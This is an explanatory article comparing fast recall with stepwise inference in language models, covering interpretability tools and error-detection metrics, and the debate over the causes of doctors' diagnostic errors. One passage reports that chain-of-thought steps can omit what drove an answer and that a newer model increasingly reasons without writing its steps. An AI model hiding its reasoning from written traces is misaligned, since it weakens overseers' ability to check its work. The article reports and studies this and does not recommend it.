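# Do fast recall and stepwise inference inside language models predict different errors?

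## What are fast recall and stepwise inference in a language model?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers a question by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. In fast recall, the answer comes straight from an association the model learned in training, as with "the capital of Australia is". In stepwise inference, the model combines two or more facts to reach the answer. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, can sometimes tell which of the two happened on a given question. It is much less settled whether knowing this helps predict the model's mistakes.

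### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer. Text enters it as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. The list that represents one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. A layer doesn't replace the hidden state. It adds to it, roughly like this:

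new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Of the two additions, attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) processes information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). In "the capital of Australia is", the model makes its prediction at the word "is". At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state there holds nothing about Australia, so attention has to bring that information over. The MLP blocks consist of many simple units called neurons, each of which responds to certain patterns in the hidden state by adding its own contribution to it.

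After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the layers again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass.

### Recall, latent inference and written reasoning

Fast recall means producing an answer from a stored association between the input and the answer, without computing an intermediate result. For example, a model might answer "What is the capital of Australia?" this way.

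A model can answer "What is the capital of the country that has the Great Barrier Reef?" by working out that the country is Australia and then recalling that Australia's capital is Canberra. If it does this without writing "Australia" anywhere, it has performed latent inference, which means combining facts inside its layers through an unstated intermediate result. That intermediate result, here Australia, is called the bridge entity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced this kind of inference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

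The model may also skip Australia altogether. If its training text often mentioned the reef and Canberra together, it could take a shortcut, using a direct association between them to reach the right answer without the step that the question calls for. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, that models frequently take such shortcuts. So the form of a question doesn't determine the pathway, meaning the set of internal components and the flow of information that produced the answer. Direct association and stepwise inference can also run side by side, as they did in the Dallas case.

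Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is a third process, in which the model writes out steps before its answer ("The Great Barrier Reef is in Australia. The capital of Australia is..."), and every written token becomes input for the next pass. Pan and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence that these steps can leave out what drove the answer, although people often treat them as a transcript of the computation. Written reasoning can also include the other two processes, since each token comes from a forward pass that may involve recall, latent inference or both.

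"Fast recall" means that a model retrieves an answer directly, not that it takes less time. A standard transformer performs a fixed depth of computation per token, as Pan and colleagues explain, so the pass that yields "Canberra" goes through the same layers whether the model retrieved the city directly or used Australia as an intermediate step. The reef question takes slightly more computation only because it has more tokens. The term resembles psychology's distinction between Type 1 thinking, which is quick, automatic recognition, and Type 2 thinking, which is slow, conscious analysis, but that contrast in speed is misleading for a model's unwritten computation.

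Latent inference uses up depth. The bridge entity has to be available early enough for later layers to use it, and a model with too few layers runs out of them before the chain is complete. A similar limit holds in theory. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve problems whose necessary chain of steps grows with the size of the input, at least when it must answer without writing anything down first.

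Written reasoning lifts that limit, and it is the best candidate for a slow process in the ordinary sense because it takes more time. A 30-layer model that writes a hundred tokens before its answer runs through its layers a hundred extra times, for 3,000 extra layer steps. Part of the benefit may come from these extra passes rather than the words. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved complex problems after generating only rows of dots.

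A single pass may still contain a real division, though not one of speed. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a privileged set of internal representations that serves flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Unwritten reasoning is also becoming more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into its chain of thought. When it does this, there are fewer written steps to check for errors.

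### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. For example, they might run a model on thousands of questions, save a hidden state from each, label each answer right or wrong, and train the classifier to tell right from wrong. If the classifier also works on new questions, the hidden states contain information about correctness, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. A probe might find "Australia" in the hidden states on the reef question even though the model reached Canberra through a direct link from the reef, without using "Australia". Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of error probes in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They argue that these probes can detect that an internal state goes along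 with a mistake but cannot explain why the computation led to one.

A correlation may be enough to forecast errors, but it doesn't show that an answer was wrong *because* the model relied on recall.

Researchers can get more evidence by intervening, which means changing or blocking part of the computation and observing the output. They can patch a hidden state by overwriting it with one saved from a run on a different question. They can also block attention between two positions, so that information about the reef doesn't reach the end of the sentence, or switch off a group of neurons. If replacing the internal representation of Australia with that of Japan changes the answer from "Canberra" to "Tokyo", the model was using the bridge entity, Australia, to answer that question.

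A failed intervention is harder to interpret. If the answer doesn't change, the blocked component may have done nothing, or a parallel pathway may have carried the same information (models often have several). Successful interventions also need some care, because they can be stronger than anything that occurs naturally in the model. In their inhibition experiments, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their original value rather than to zero.

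Probes and interventions both work best when researchers already have a guess to test. Transcoders and attribution graphs help them form one. Researchers developed transcoders because of a long-standing belief that a single neuron typically mixes several unrelated concepts, which would make neurons useless as units of explanation. That belief came under dispute in late 2026. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In November, Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the dispute continues.

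A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP block. It takes in the same hidden state and approximates the block's output using a very large set of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Training minimises both the squared difference between its output and the block's and a penalty for active features. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Australia" or "say a capital city". The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

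Once transcoders stand in for the MLP blocks, researchers can draw an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others, and the answer, on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the strength of each arrow as a simple product:

influence of feature A on feature B = activation of A × weight of the connection from A to B

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The raw graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. Their usual settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

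An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. In an 18-layer test model, the substitute built from the best set of transcoders produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right, so the result doesn't show how faithful the substitute is when the model makes a mistake, which matters for a study of errors. Adding "error nodes" makes the outputs match exactly on any single prompt, but nobody can interpret these nodes, and on some prompts they dominate the graph.

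The graphs also take as given where attention moved information, so they don't show why it moved there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model picked (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but left out the most interesting step, how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

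Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say the published cases are the successes. Each graph also covers only one prompt. A later review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations describes the graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To predict errors, researchers have to collect many traces from both right and wrong answers and look for a pattern across them. They then have to intervene on the model itself to confirm that the pattern exists there and not just in the stand-in model used to build the graphs.

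### Measuring how well a detector finds errors

Most studies that try to predict errors report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four right answers scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all four right answers, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The detector orders nine of the twelve pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

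AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can make a detector look far more useful than it is. Zhao and colleagues built an error detector from attribution graphs. One test used the written steps of a model evaluating true-or-false expressions, and the detector reached an AUROC of 0.76, well ahead of the alternatives they tried. But only 0.2% of the steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of the errors, the detector had to flag 79% of the correct steps too. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 19 of the 20 errors and raise about 7,900 false alarms.

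### Frequency, kind and detectability

The claim that recall and latent inference "predict different errors" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

Comparing error rates on one-step and two-step questions can't show whether one pathway errs more often, because a two-step question gives the model two chances to fail. If a model gets each single fact right 90% of the time, and its errors on the two facts in a chain are independent, it will get the chain right 81% of the time. The error rate nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%, even though latent inference itself hasn't failed. A fair test has to check that the model knows the separate facts, and also which pathway it took, because of the shortcuts.

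Two pathways could fail equally often but produce different kinds of errors that call for quite different precautions. On the reef question, a model might answer "Sydney" because it is the more famous city, "Australia" because it stopped at the bridge entity, or "Wellington" because it went through the wrong country. An accuracy score counts all three the same. A user would see at once that "Australia" doesn't answer the question, but could easily accept "Sydney".

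Testing whether one pathway's errors are easier to detect requires a separate AUROC for each pathway, because a good overall AUROC can be misleading. In an invented example, a model answers 10 of 100 recall questions and 40 of 100 two-step questions wrong. A detector that flags every answer to a two-step question and no others has an overall AUROC of 0.70, counting ties as half, because two-step answers are wrong more often. Its AUROC within each group is 0.5, because it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

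## Do doctors' diagnostic errors come from fast thinking?

Doctors also reach some answers by recognition and others by working through steps, and medical researchers have argued for decades about which of the two causes misdiagnoses. A doctor who sees a painful band of blisters that stops at the midline of the body will usually think of shingles at once. A headache is harder to diagnose because it has about 300 possible causes, according to *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* (Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie, 2023).

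Psychologists distinguish fast from slow thinking with dual-process theory, which calls them Type 1 and Type 2. In a diagnosis, Type 1 thinking matches what the doctor sees with something already in memory, while Type 2 thinking applies rules or tests one hypothesis after another. *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning* (Croskerry, 2009) applies the theory to medicine. In this model, doctors use Type 1 thinking if they recognise the illness and Type 2 if they don't. Either type can override the other, and with enough repetition doctors come to recognise problems that once needed Type 2 thinking.

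Hardly anyone in the debate denies that doctors think both quickly and step by step. The disagreement is about where diagnostic errors come from. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie put the rate of diagnostic failure across medicine at 10–15%.

### Two accounts of a missed diagnosis

In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) gave the following case to residents, who are doctors in specialist training. A 32-year-old woman has had sharp abdominal pain for two days. The pain began around her navel and is moving to the lower right. She has vomited twice and is having IVF treatment. Her symptoms look like appendicitis, but the most likely diagnosis is ovarian torsion, a twisted ovary.

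According to the bias account, the doctor's Type 1 thinking produced the error and Type 2 thinking didn't correct it. Pain that moves to the lower right is so typical of appendicitis that the diagnosis came to mind immediately, and the doctor stopped there. Type 1 thinking relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. Their systematic failures are called cognitive biases. The doctor's error might count as anchoring (fixing on a striking feature and never adjusting) or premature closure (no longer considering alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis). Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician in Canada, is the best-known defender of this account.

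On the knowledge account, the doctor didn't know, or didn't recall, that IVF makes torsion more likely, and five more minutes of thought wouldn't have helped. Its defenders include Geoff Norman, Jonathan Sherbino, Silvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that both types of thinking produce errors when the doctor lacks access to the right knowledge. Type 1 draws mostly on remembered patients, and Type 2 on formal, textbook knowledge. In *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) compare the two types to engines and knowledge to the fuel, and they attribute errors to knowledge rather than to either type of thinking.

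The two accounts lead to opposite predictions on three points:

| | If biases cause most errors | If missing knowledge causes most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | More knowledge and experience won't reduce errors | More knowledge and experience will reduce errors |
| Speed | Hurry and distraction crowd out Type 2 thinking, so errors rise | Hurry and distraction make little difference |
| Correction | Doctors fix errors by learning to spot a bias and switching to analysis | Doctors fix errors by applying specific knowledge about the case |

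Supporters of the knowledge account wrote both columns of the table, and the first row is unfair to their opponents. In Croskerry's model, experience turns problems that need slow thinking into familiar ones, so the model doesn't imply that experience is useless.

Experience improves diagnosis up to a point. In *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns*, a brain-imaging study, gastroenterology specialists diagnosed 77% of cases correctly and second-year medical students 62%. The specialists were also faster, taking 5.5 seconds per case compared with 8.2. Among doctors already in practice, however, most studies find that accuracy falls slightly with age.

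*How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes work from the 1970s that gives a better argument for the knowledge account. Researchers asked doctors and students to think aloud while examining simulated patients, hoping to find the reasoning process that made experts better. They found that both groups reasoned in much the same way, but the experts had better hypotheses. A doctor's performance on one case also didn't predict the same doctor's performance on another, and later studies found the same within a single specialty. If errors came from a general habit of careless thinking, careless doctors should do badly on all kinds of cases.

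The evidence on hurry and distraction is mixed. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* describes an experiment in which 41 doctors diagnosed cases with interruptions and 37 without. Their average accuracy scores were almost identical, 0.95 and 0.94. But the interrupted doctors took 38% longer per case, so they may have compensated by spending more time, which isn't always possible in an emergency department. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2016), residents made more errors under severe time pressure, when they were repeatedly told that they were behind schedule. Courses that teach doctors to spot their biases have not reduced errors in the trials that Pelaccia and colleagues review.

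### Are fast diagnoses less accurate?

If errors come mainly from Type 1 thinking, quick diagnoses should be wrong more often. *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy* (Sherbino, Dore and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 75 Canadian medical graduates recruited straight after a licensing exam. Each participant diagnosed 25 written cases of varying difficulty. The overall correlation between response time and accuracy was −0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1, so faster diagnoses were more often correct.

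One objection is that doctors diagnose easy cases both faster and more accurately. *Deciding about fast and slow decisions* (Croskerry, Petrie and colleagues, 2014) makes the related point that ease and accuracy seem to depend on how characteristic the symptoms are, and that speed alone doesn't distinguish the two types of thinking. Comparing a language model's error rates on one-step and two-step questions has a similar problem.

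Sherbino and colleagues found the pattern within 23 of the 25 cases when each was analysed separately, with everyone reading the same text, and it remained after they corrected for participants' exam scores. So case difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Still, the same case can be harder for some doctors than for others. In 19 of the 25 cases, participants with more experience of that particular disease were more accurate, and a doctor who has seen a disease before will probably recognise it sooner.

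Suppose a hundred doctors read the same case. Sixty recognise the disease and answer in 40 seconds, and 54 of them are right. The other forty don't recognise it and think for 90 seconds, and 16 of them are right. If those forty had to answer after 40 seconds, only 8 would be right. The extra time doubles their score, but they still do much worse than the fast doctors (40% against 90%). These results would give the same correlation between time and accuracy whether the extra time had helped the slow doctors, harmed them or made no difference.

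The correlation rules out the simple idea that errors were concentrated among the quick answers. Anyone using response time to find suspect diagnoses in this group should have flagged the slow ones.

Response time is also a risky measure of the type of thinking. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (2015) argues that people also answer faster when the options are easier to tell apart, so a quick choice needn't be an intuitive one. Similar data can even support opposite conclusions. Hess, Lipner and colleagues (2013) argued in favour of reflection, using residents' response times and changed answers on 80 diagnosis questions from a certification exam. The residents changed 12% of their answers, and a change from wrong to right was almost twice as likely as the reverse. But they chose which answers to change, presumably the ones they already doubted.

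Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by setting the time themselves. In *The influence of viewing time on visual diagnostic accuracy*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) showed doctors chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) for between 175 milliseconds and one second. The doctors picked out 78% of the abnormal X-rays and 67% of the abnormal tracings. A second experiment allowed up to 20 seconds. According to Pelaccia and colleagues' summary, the doctors then caught slightly more abnormal images but also raised more false alarms, so overall accuracy barely changed between 5 and 20 seconds. Doctors can evidently learn a lot from a glance, though sorting images into normal and abnormal is a much narrower task than diagnosing a patient.

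Researchers have also asked doctors to think aloud, which gives more direct evidence of how they reached an answer. In *Diagnostic reasoning strategies and diagnostic success*, Coderre and colleagues (2003) recorded experts and non-experts working on gastroenterology cases and sorted their reasoning into strategies. In pattern recognition, the doctor goes straight to a diagnosis. In hypothetico-deductive reasoning, the doctor lists candidates and tests each against the findings. In scheme-inductive reasoning, the doctor works down a tree of causes and rules out whole branches. Pattern recognition and scheme-inductive reasoning each had significantly higher odds of a correct diagnosis than hypothetico-deductive reasoning.

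That fits poorly with a simple contrast between fast and slow thinking, because working down a tree is also stepwise. The strategy that did worst is the one doctors can use when they have neither a ready answer nor well-organised knowledge of the subject, which is consistent with the knowledge account. But on short-answer questions, people use recognition alone more often for straightforward cases than for difficult ones, so here too pattern recognition may succeed partly because it is used on easier cases. Thinking aloud also has limited value for studying Type 1 thinking, which is largely unconscious.

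### Experiments that mislead doctors

Researchers have to create a bias to show that it causes errors. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues did this for availability bias, the tendency to overrate a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). Residents studied a set of cases, then diagnosed new ones. When a new case resembled an earlier one but had a different cause, they tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis. In a later experiment, reading a description of a disease was enough to produce the effect.

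When doctors make these errors, they diagnose a disease they saw recently, so someone who knew what they had just seen could have predicted the wrong answer.

Yet the same process also helps doctors. In two dermatology experiments, seeing an earlier example from the same disease category made doctors more accurate on a later one. Remembering a similar patient is harmful when the new patient has a different disease, but in ordinary practice, patients who look alike probably tend to have the same one. The bias experiments use cases that look alike but have different diagnoses, so they show that availability bias can cause misdiagnosis but give little evidence of how often it does.

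It is also unclear which doctors the bias affects most. According to a Health Imaging report on the study, Mamede and colleagues suspected that doctors with years of practice might be more susceptible than residents because they rely more on recognition. A later experiment by Mamede and other colleagues, which Staal and colleagues cite, found that doctors who knew more of the features that distinguish the relevant diseases were less susceptible. Both could be true, because doctors with more years of practice may not know more about a specific disease.

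Staal and colleagues' own experiment is the most revealing of these studies because it tracked doctors' attention while they were being misled. Nineteen residents wore an eye-tracker while diagnosing 12 written cases, including the woman with abdominal pain. Each case came with a diagnosis supposedly suggested by a colleague, and half of these suggestions were correct. The residents' accuracy was 57% with a correct suggestion and 20% with an incorrect one.

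This result strongly supports the bias account. Each suggestion was right for about half the residents and wrong for the rest, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But every version included a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from wrong suggestions misleading residents and how much from right ones supplying the answer. Even with a correct suggestion, some residents got the diagnosis wrong. When the screen correctly suggested "ovarian torsion", only three in ten residents chose it.

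The eye movements fit the bias account less well. If the misled residents had focused on the suggestion and ignored everything else, they should have spent less time looking at the evidence for the correct diagnosis. But they looked at it for 3.9 seconds on average, about as long as the residents who had received the correct suggestion. Only the residents who overturned a wrong suggestion looked longer, averaging 6.3 seconds. Staal and colleagues think these residents probably looked longer because they already knew which findings mattered, but acknowledge that looking longer could instead have led them to the right answer.

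The residents gave little sign of knowing when they were wrong. Their average confidence was between 64% and 67% in every condition, and it was 67% both when they accepted a good suggestion and when a bad one led them to an error.

### Looking back at real errors

Experiments can't show what share of real errors comes from biases, so proponents of the bias account rely on reviews of actual cases, above all Graber, Franklin and Gordon's *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005). They collected 100 errors involving internists (specialists in adult internal medicine) from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, then looked for causes in the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors, and system faults, such as poor communication, contributed to 65%. Seven errors involved neither, so 46 must have involved both. Premature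 closure was the most common cause, and faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie cite the study for their statement that about 75% of diagnostic failures have a cognitive origin. That is a fair reading, but an error with a cognitive origin need not come from a bias, let alone a Type 1 bias. Graber and colleagues' list of cognitive factors includes faulty perception and misjudging how important a finding is, and errors from heuristics are only one entry. The two sides also disagree about premature closure. Croskerry's side traces it to anchoring on a first impression, while the knowledge side argues that it happens while a doctor is gathering and weighing information, which sounds more like a failure of Type 2 thinking.

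The finding on knowledge doesn't hold in every study either. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, a study of closed malpractice claims, identified failures of judgment in 79% of 181 diagnostic errors and failures of knowledge in 48%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that biases and knowledge gaps contribute to a similar degree, but cites a single source for this. How much each contributes is unknown, partly because reviewers have to infer what another doctor was thinking.

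Physicians may not be able to identify biases in a case reliably. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight case reports and mark which biases from a list were present. The physicians belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they could be expected to know the subject. Their agreement on individual biases, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

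Half the reports ended with an outcome implying that the diagnosis was correct and half with one implying that it was wrong. The physicians saw an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. This is hindsight bias, in which people judge the reasoning behind a decision more harshly once they know that it turned out badly. For example, settling early on a diagnosis seems efficient if the diagnosis is right but is called premature closure if it is wrong. Hindsight bias is a serious problem for any review that starts from known errors, as Graber and colleagues' did.

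However, Zwaan and colleagues made the test hard by using deliberately ambiguous cases. Physicians might agree better on a blatant example of anchoring. Two of Zwaan's coauthors, Norman and Sherbino, are also leading critics of the bias account. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a replication with clearer cases by researchers who support the bias account would be useful.

### What missing knowledge doesn't explain

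Some evidence still favours Croskerry's side over the view that errors come simply from a lack of knowledge. Doctors often miss diseases they know well. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie cite a review of 31 autopsy studies in intensive care, in which 28% of patients had a missed diagnosis and the diseases missed most often were common ones. This is partly because doctors have more chances to miss common diseases, but the authors also think that doctors were concentrating on more complex illnesses.

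Sleep deprivation is a better example. In one study they cite, diagnostic failures rose fivefold among trainees after a level of sleep deprivation that is common in hospitals. Trainees don't lose their medical knowledge overnight, so how they used it must have changed, although this doesn't show whether Type 1 or Type 2 thinking suffered.

Croskerry, Petrie and colleagues also doubt that artificial experiments capture clinical work, which is a good objection to much of the evidence for the knowledge account. Doctors reading a written case get the history, examination findings and test results on one page, whereas in a clinic they have to decide what to ask and when to stop. If premature closure causes errors because doctors stop asking questions too soon, an experiment that supplies all the answers in advance will mostly miss this effect.

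For the same reason, Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie distinguish proximal causes from distal ones. The proximal cause here is that nobody asked the patient about fertility treatment. The distal cause might be that the doctor had anchored on appendicitis and saw no reason to ask. They recommend a "cognitive autopsy", in which a trained interviewer reconstructs the doctor's thinking. This would give better evidence than a chart review, but both the interviewer and the doctor would still know how the case ended.

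The two accounts are closer than they first look. Norman and colleagues write of a lack of *access* to knowledge, which can cover a tired doctor who knows all about ovarian torsion but doesn't think of it. Croskerry might call the same lapse anchoring. Interpreted that broadly, the knowledge account can explain almost any error, which makes it harder to test. The two still disagree about training. Croskerry would train the doctor to notice the moment and stop to think, while Norman would have the doctor see more patients with ovarian torsion.

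## When does slower reasoning reduce diagnostic errors?

Doctors sometimes miss diseases they know well, and researchers have tried many ways to make them slow down and think again. Asking doctors to be careful has rarely helped, but giving them a written procedure for testing a diagnosis often has, mainly when doctors with some experience used it on difficult or misleading cases.

### More time

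In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues gave 20 internal medicine cases to 204 second-year residents in Canada. They told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent 89 seconds per case and the quick group 69. The careful group diagnosed 45.0% of the cases correctly and the quick group 44.5%, which was not a significant difference.

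The researchers tested the quick group in 2010 and the careful group in 2011 instead of assigning residents at random, so a difference in ability between the two years could have hidden a benefit of slowing down. Residents can do a good deal of analysis in 69 seconds, so finding no benefit from another 20 seconds doesn't show that Type 2 thinking is useless.

In a randomised trial, Ilgen and colleagues made the two conditions more different by asking 393 clinicians, from medical students to faculty, either to give their first impression or to follow a "directed search" for the diagnosis. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.12), but it depended heavily on the complexity of the case and the clinician's experience. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, by Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, reviewed seven experiments with similar instructions.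 Five showed no significant difference between groups, but accuracy improved in another that used a directed search.

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) reports that neither slower conditions nor freedom from interruptions made emergency physicians and residents more accurate in a study by Monteiro and colleagues (2015).

Doctors may not use extra time even when they have it. In *Diagnostic Errors*, Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022) randomised 36 trainee maxillofacial surgeons in Peshawar to 15 or 30 minutes for ten written cases. The number of errors didn't differ significantly (p = 0.74), but the groups averaged 52 and 68 seconds per case, so the group with 15 minutes typically finished in under nine minutes. The shorter limit can't have put much pressure on most of them, and with 18 trainees in each group, the researchers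 could have detected only a large effect.

Time pressure can harm diagnosis, as it did when experimenters kept telling residents that they were behind schedule. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* attributes this to stress and to doctors thinking of fewer possible diagnoses. So doctors seem to need some minimum amount of time, but extra seconds beyond that help little on a written case.

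When doctors slow down without being told to, it is often because they are struggling. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, timed 117 internal medicine residents on eight written cases each. The residents averaged 115 seconds when they were right and 129 when they were wrong. This comparison is within each resident, so the difference can't simply reflect better doctors being faster. But like Sherbino and colleagues' correlation between time and accuracy, it doesn't show how extra time would affect their accuracy.

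### Second looks, bias training and checklists

Another approach is to let doctors revisit a diagnosis. In a second experiment from 2015, Monteiro and colleagues had residents diagnose cases as fast as they could, then let them reopen any they wanted. The residents had some sense of where they had gone wrong, since they had taken longer over the cases they misdiagnosed and were more likely to reopen them. But they misdiagnosed half the cases and changed only 8% of those wrong diagnoses, which would correct at most four errors per 100 cases.

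Bias training is more ambitious because it is meant to teach doctors when they need a second look. After a one-year course, residents were better than a comparison group at defining and identifying biases in a written test, though they spotted only about a third of the biases in a set of videos. But learning about biases hasn't usually made people better at diagnosis. Pelaccia and colleagues report that Sherbino and colleagues randomised senior medical students on an emergency medicine rotation to lessons on catching their own biases or no such lessons, and the two groups made errors at the same rate on written cases.

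There is at least one exception. In a randomised trial, Jenkins trained mental health professionals to avoid specific errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, and they made fewer errors than the comparison group. Hartigan and colleagues point out that the test cases targeted those same errors. It is therefore hard to know whether the training would help with cases that weren't designed around a particular bias.

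O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a reminder instead of a course. They randomised medical professionals in Britain, Ireland and North America to diagnose cases with or without SLOW, a mnemonic that prompted them to stop and think. The cases were likely to induce bias, so the tool should have had a good chance to work. *Diagnostic Reboot* notes that the mnemonic made no difference to accuracy.

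Giving people a specific reasoning task seems to reduce diagnostic errors more than warning them does. In one experiment that Lambe and colleagues review, warning participants about misleading details had no effect, but they became more accurate when they had to reconsider the case with a misleading detail removed. In two others, participants did better when they had to consider alternative diagnoses.

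The results for checklists are similar, though less consistent. Sibbald and colleagues gave a checklist of biases to residents and cardiology fellows reading electrocardiograms, and it had no overall effect on their errors. Shimizu and colleagues (2013) compared a checklist of biases with a list of diagnoses to consider, and only the list of diagnoses made medical students more accurate. A list of diagnoses, unlike a list of biases, can remind someone of a disease. But in another comparison of 36 trainees, Khan and colleagues gave such lists to half of them and found no significant benefit (p = 0.56), though the sample was again too small to rule out a modest one.

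### Deliberate reflection

The most demanding procedure is deliberate reflection, which Silvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and their colleagues developed. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then goes back to the case and lists the findings that support it and those that don't fit. The doctor does the same for other plausible diagnoses, compares all the diagnoses and chooses again.

In one case from Mamede's collection, a 32-year-old woman wakes up so weak that she can barely get out of bed and can't walk. She has had two milder attacks in the last six months. She has also felt anxious, hot and sweaty, and has lost 4 kg despite a normal appetite. Her hands tremble slightly, her pulse is 100 and her blood potassium is very low. She takes pravastatin, a cholesterol drug.

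Suppose a doctor's first thought is that the pravastatin has damaged her muscles, a known side effect of drugs of this type. The doctor's notes might look like this:

| Possible diagnosis | Findings that fit | Findings that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect of pravastatin | Muscle weakness; she takes the drug | The attacks come and go; it doesn't explain the weight loss, sweating, tremor or low potassium |
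| Inherited periodic paralysis | Repeated attacks with low potassium | No muscle disease in her family; it doesn't explain the weight loss or sweating |
| Overactive thyroid | Weight loss, heat, sweating, tremor and anxiety; it can also cause attacks of weakness with low potassium | Nothing important |

The correct diagnosis is an overactive thyroid. All the evidence was on the page from the start, but the procedure makes the doctor look at the findings the first diagnosis doesn't explain. An instruction to be thorough doesn't ensure this, because a careful doctor could spend another minute confirming that pravastatin causes muscle weakness.

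The best-known example of slower reasoning reducing diagnostic errors is an experiment on availability bias by Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, in which residents tended to repeat a diagnosis they had recently seen. Their accuracy improved when they went back over the cases using deliberate reflection. This test particularly favoured reflection, because the experimenters had made a wrong diagnosis come to mind too easily, and many residents probably had the knowledge to reach the right one.

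Reflection can also help doctors avoid repeating a colleague's mistake. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of teaching in orthopaedics, describes a study in which 79 third-year residents diagnosed written cases that came with a referral diagnosis. They accepted a misleading referral diagnosis 17.6% of the time with reflection and 25.9% without it. When the referral was correct, their accuracy was 62.0% with reflection and 49.1% without it. Greater suspicion of referrals can't explain both improvements, because it would have lowered accuracy when the referral was correct.

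In other experiments, Mamede and colleagues found that reflection improved diagnosis mainly for complex cases. They also found that when cases had prominent but irrelevant findings, residents who reflected did better than residents who relied on resemblance to past patients. Accuracy also rose when Mamede and colleagues told participants that faculty members had found the cases difficult. Perhaps this hint helped, when telling people to be careful usually doesn't, because it gave participants a reason to doubt their first answer.

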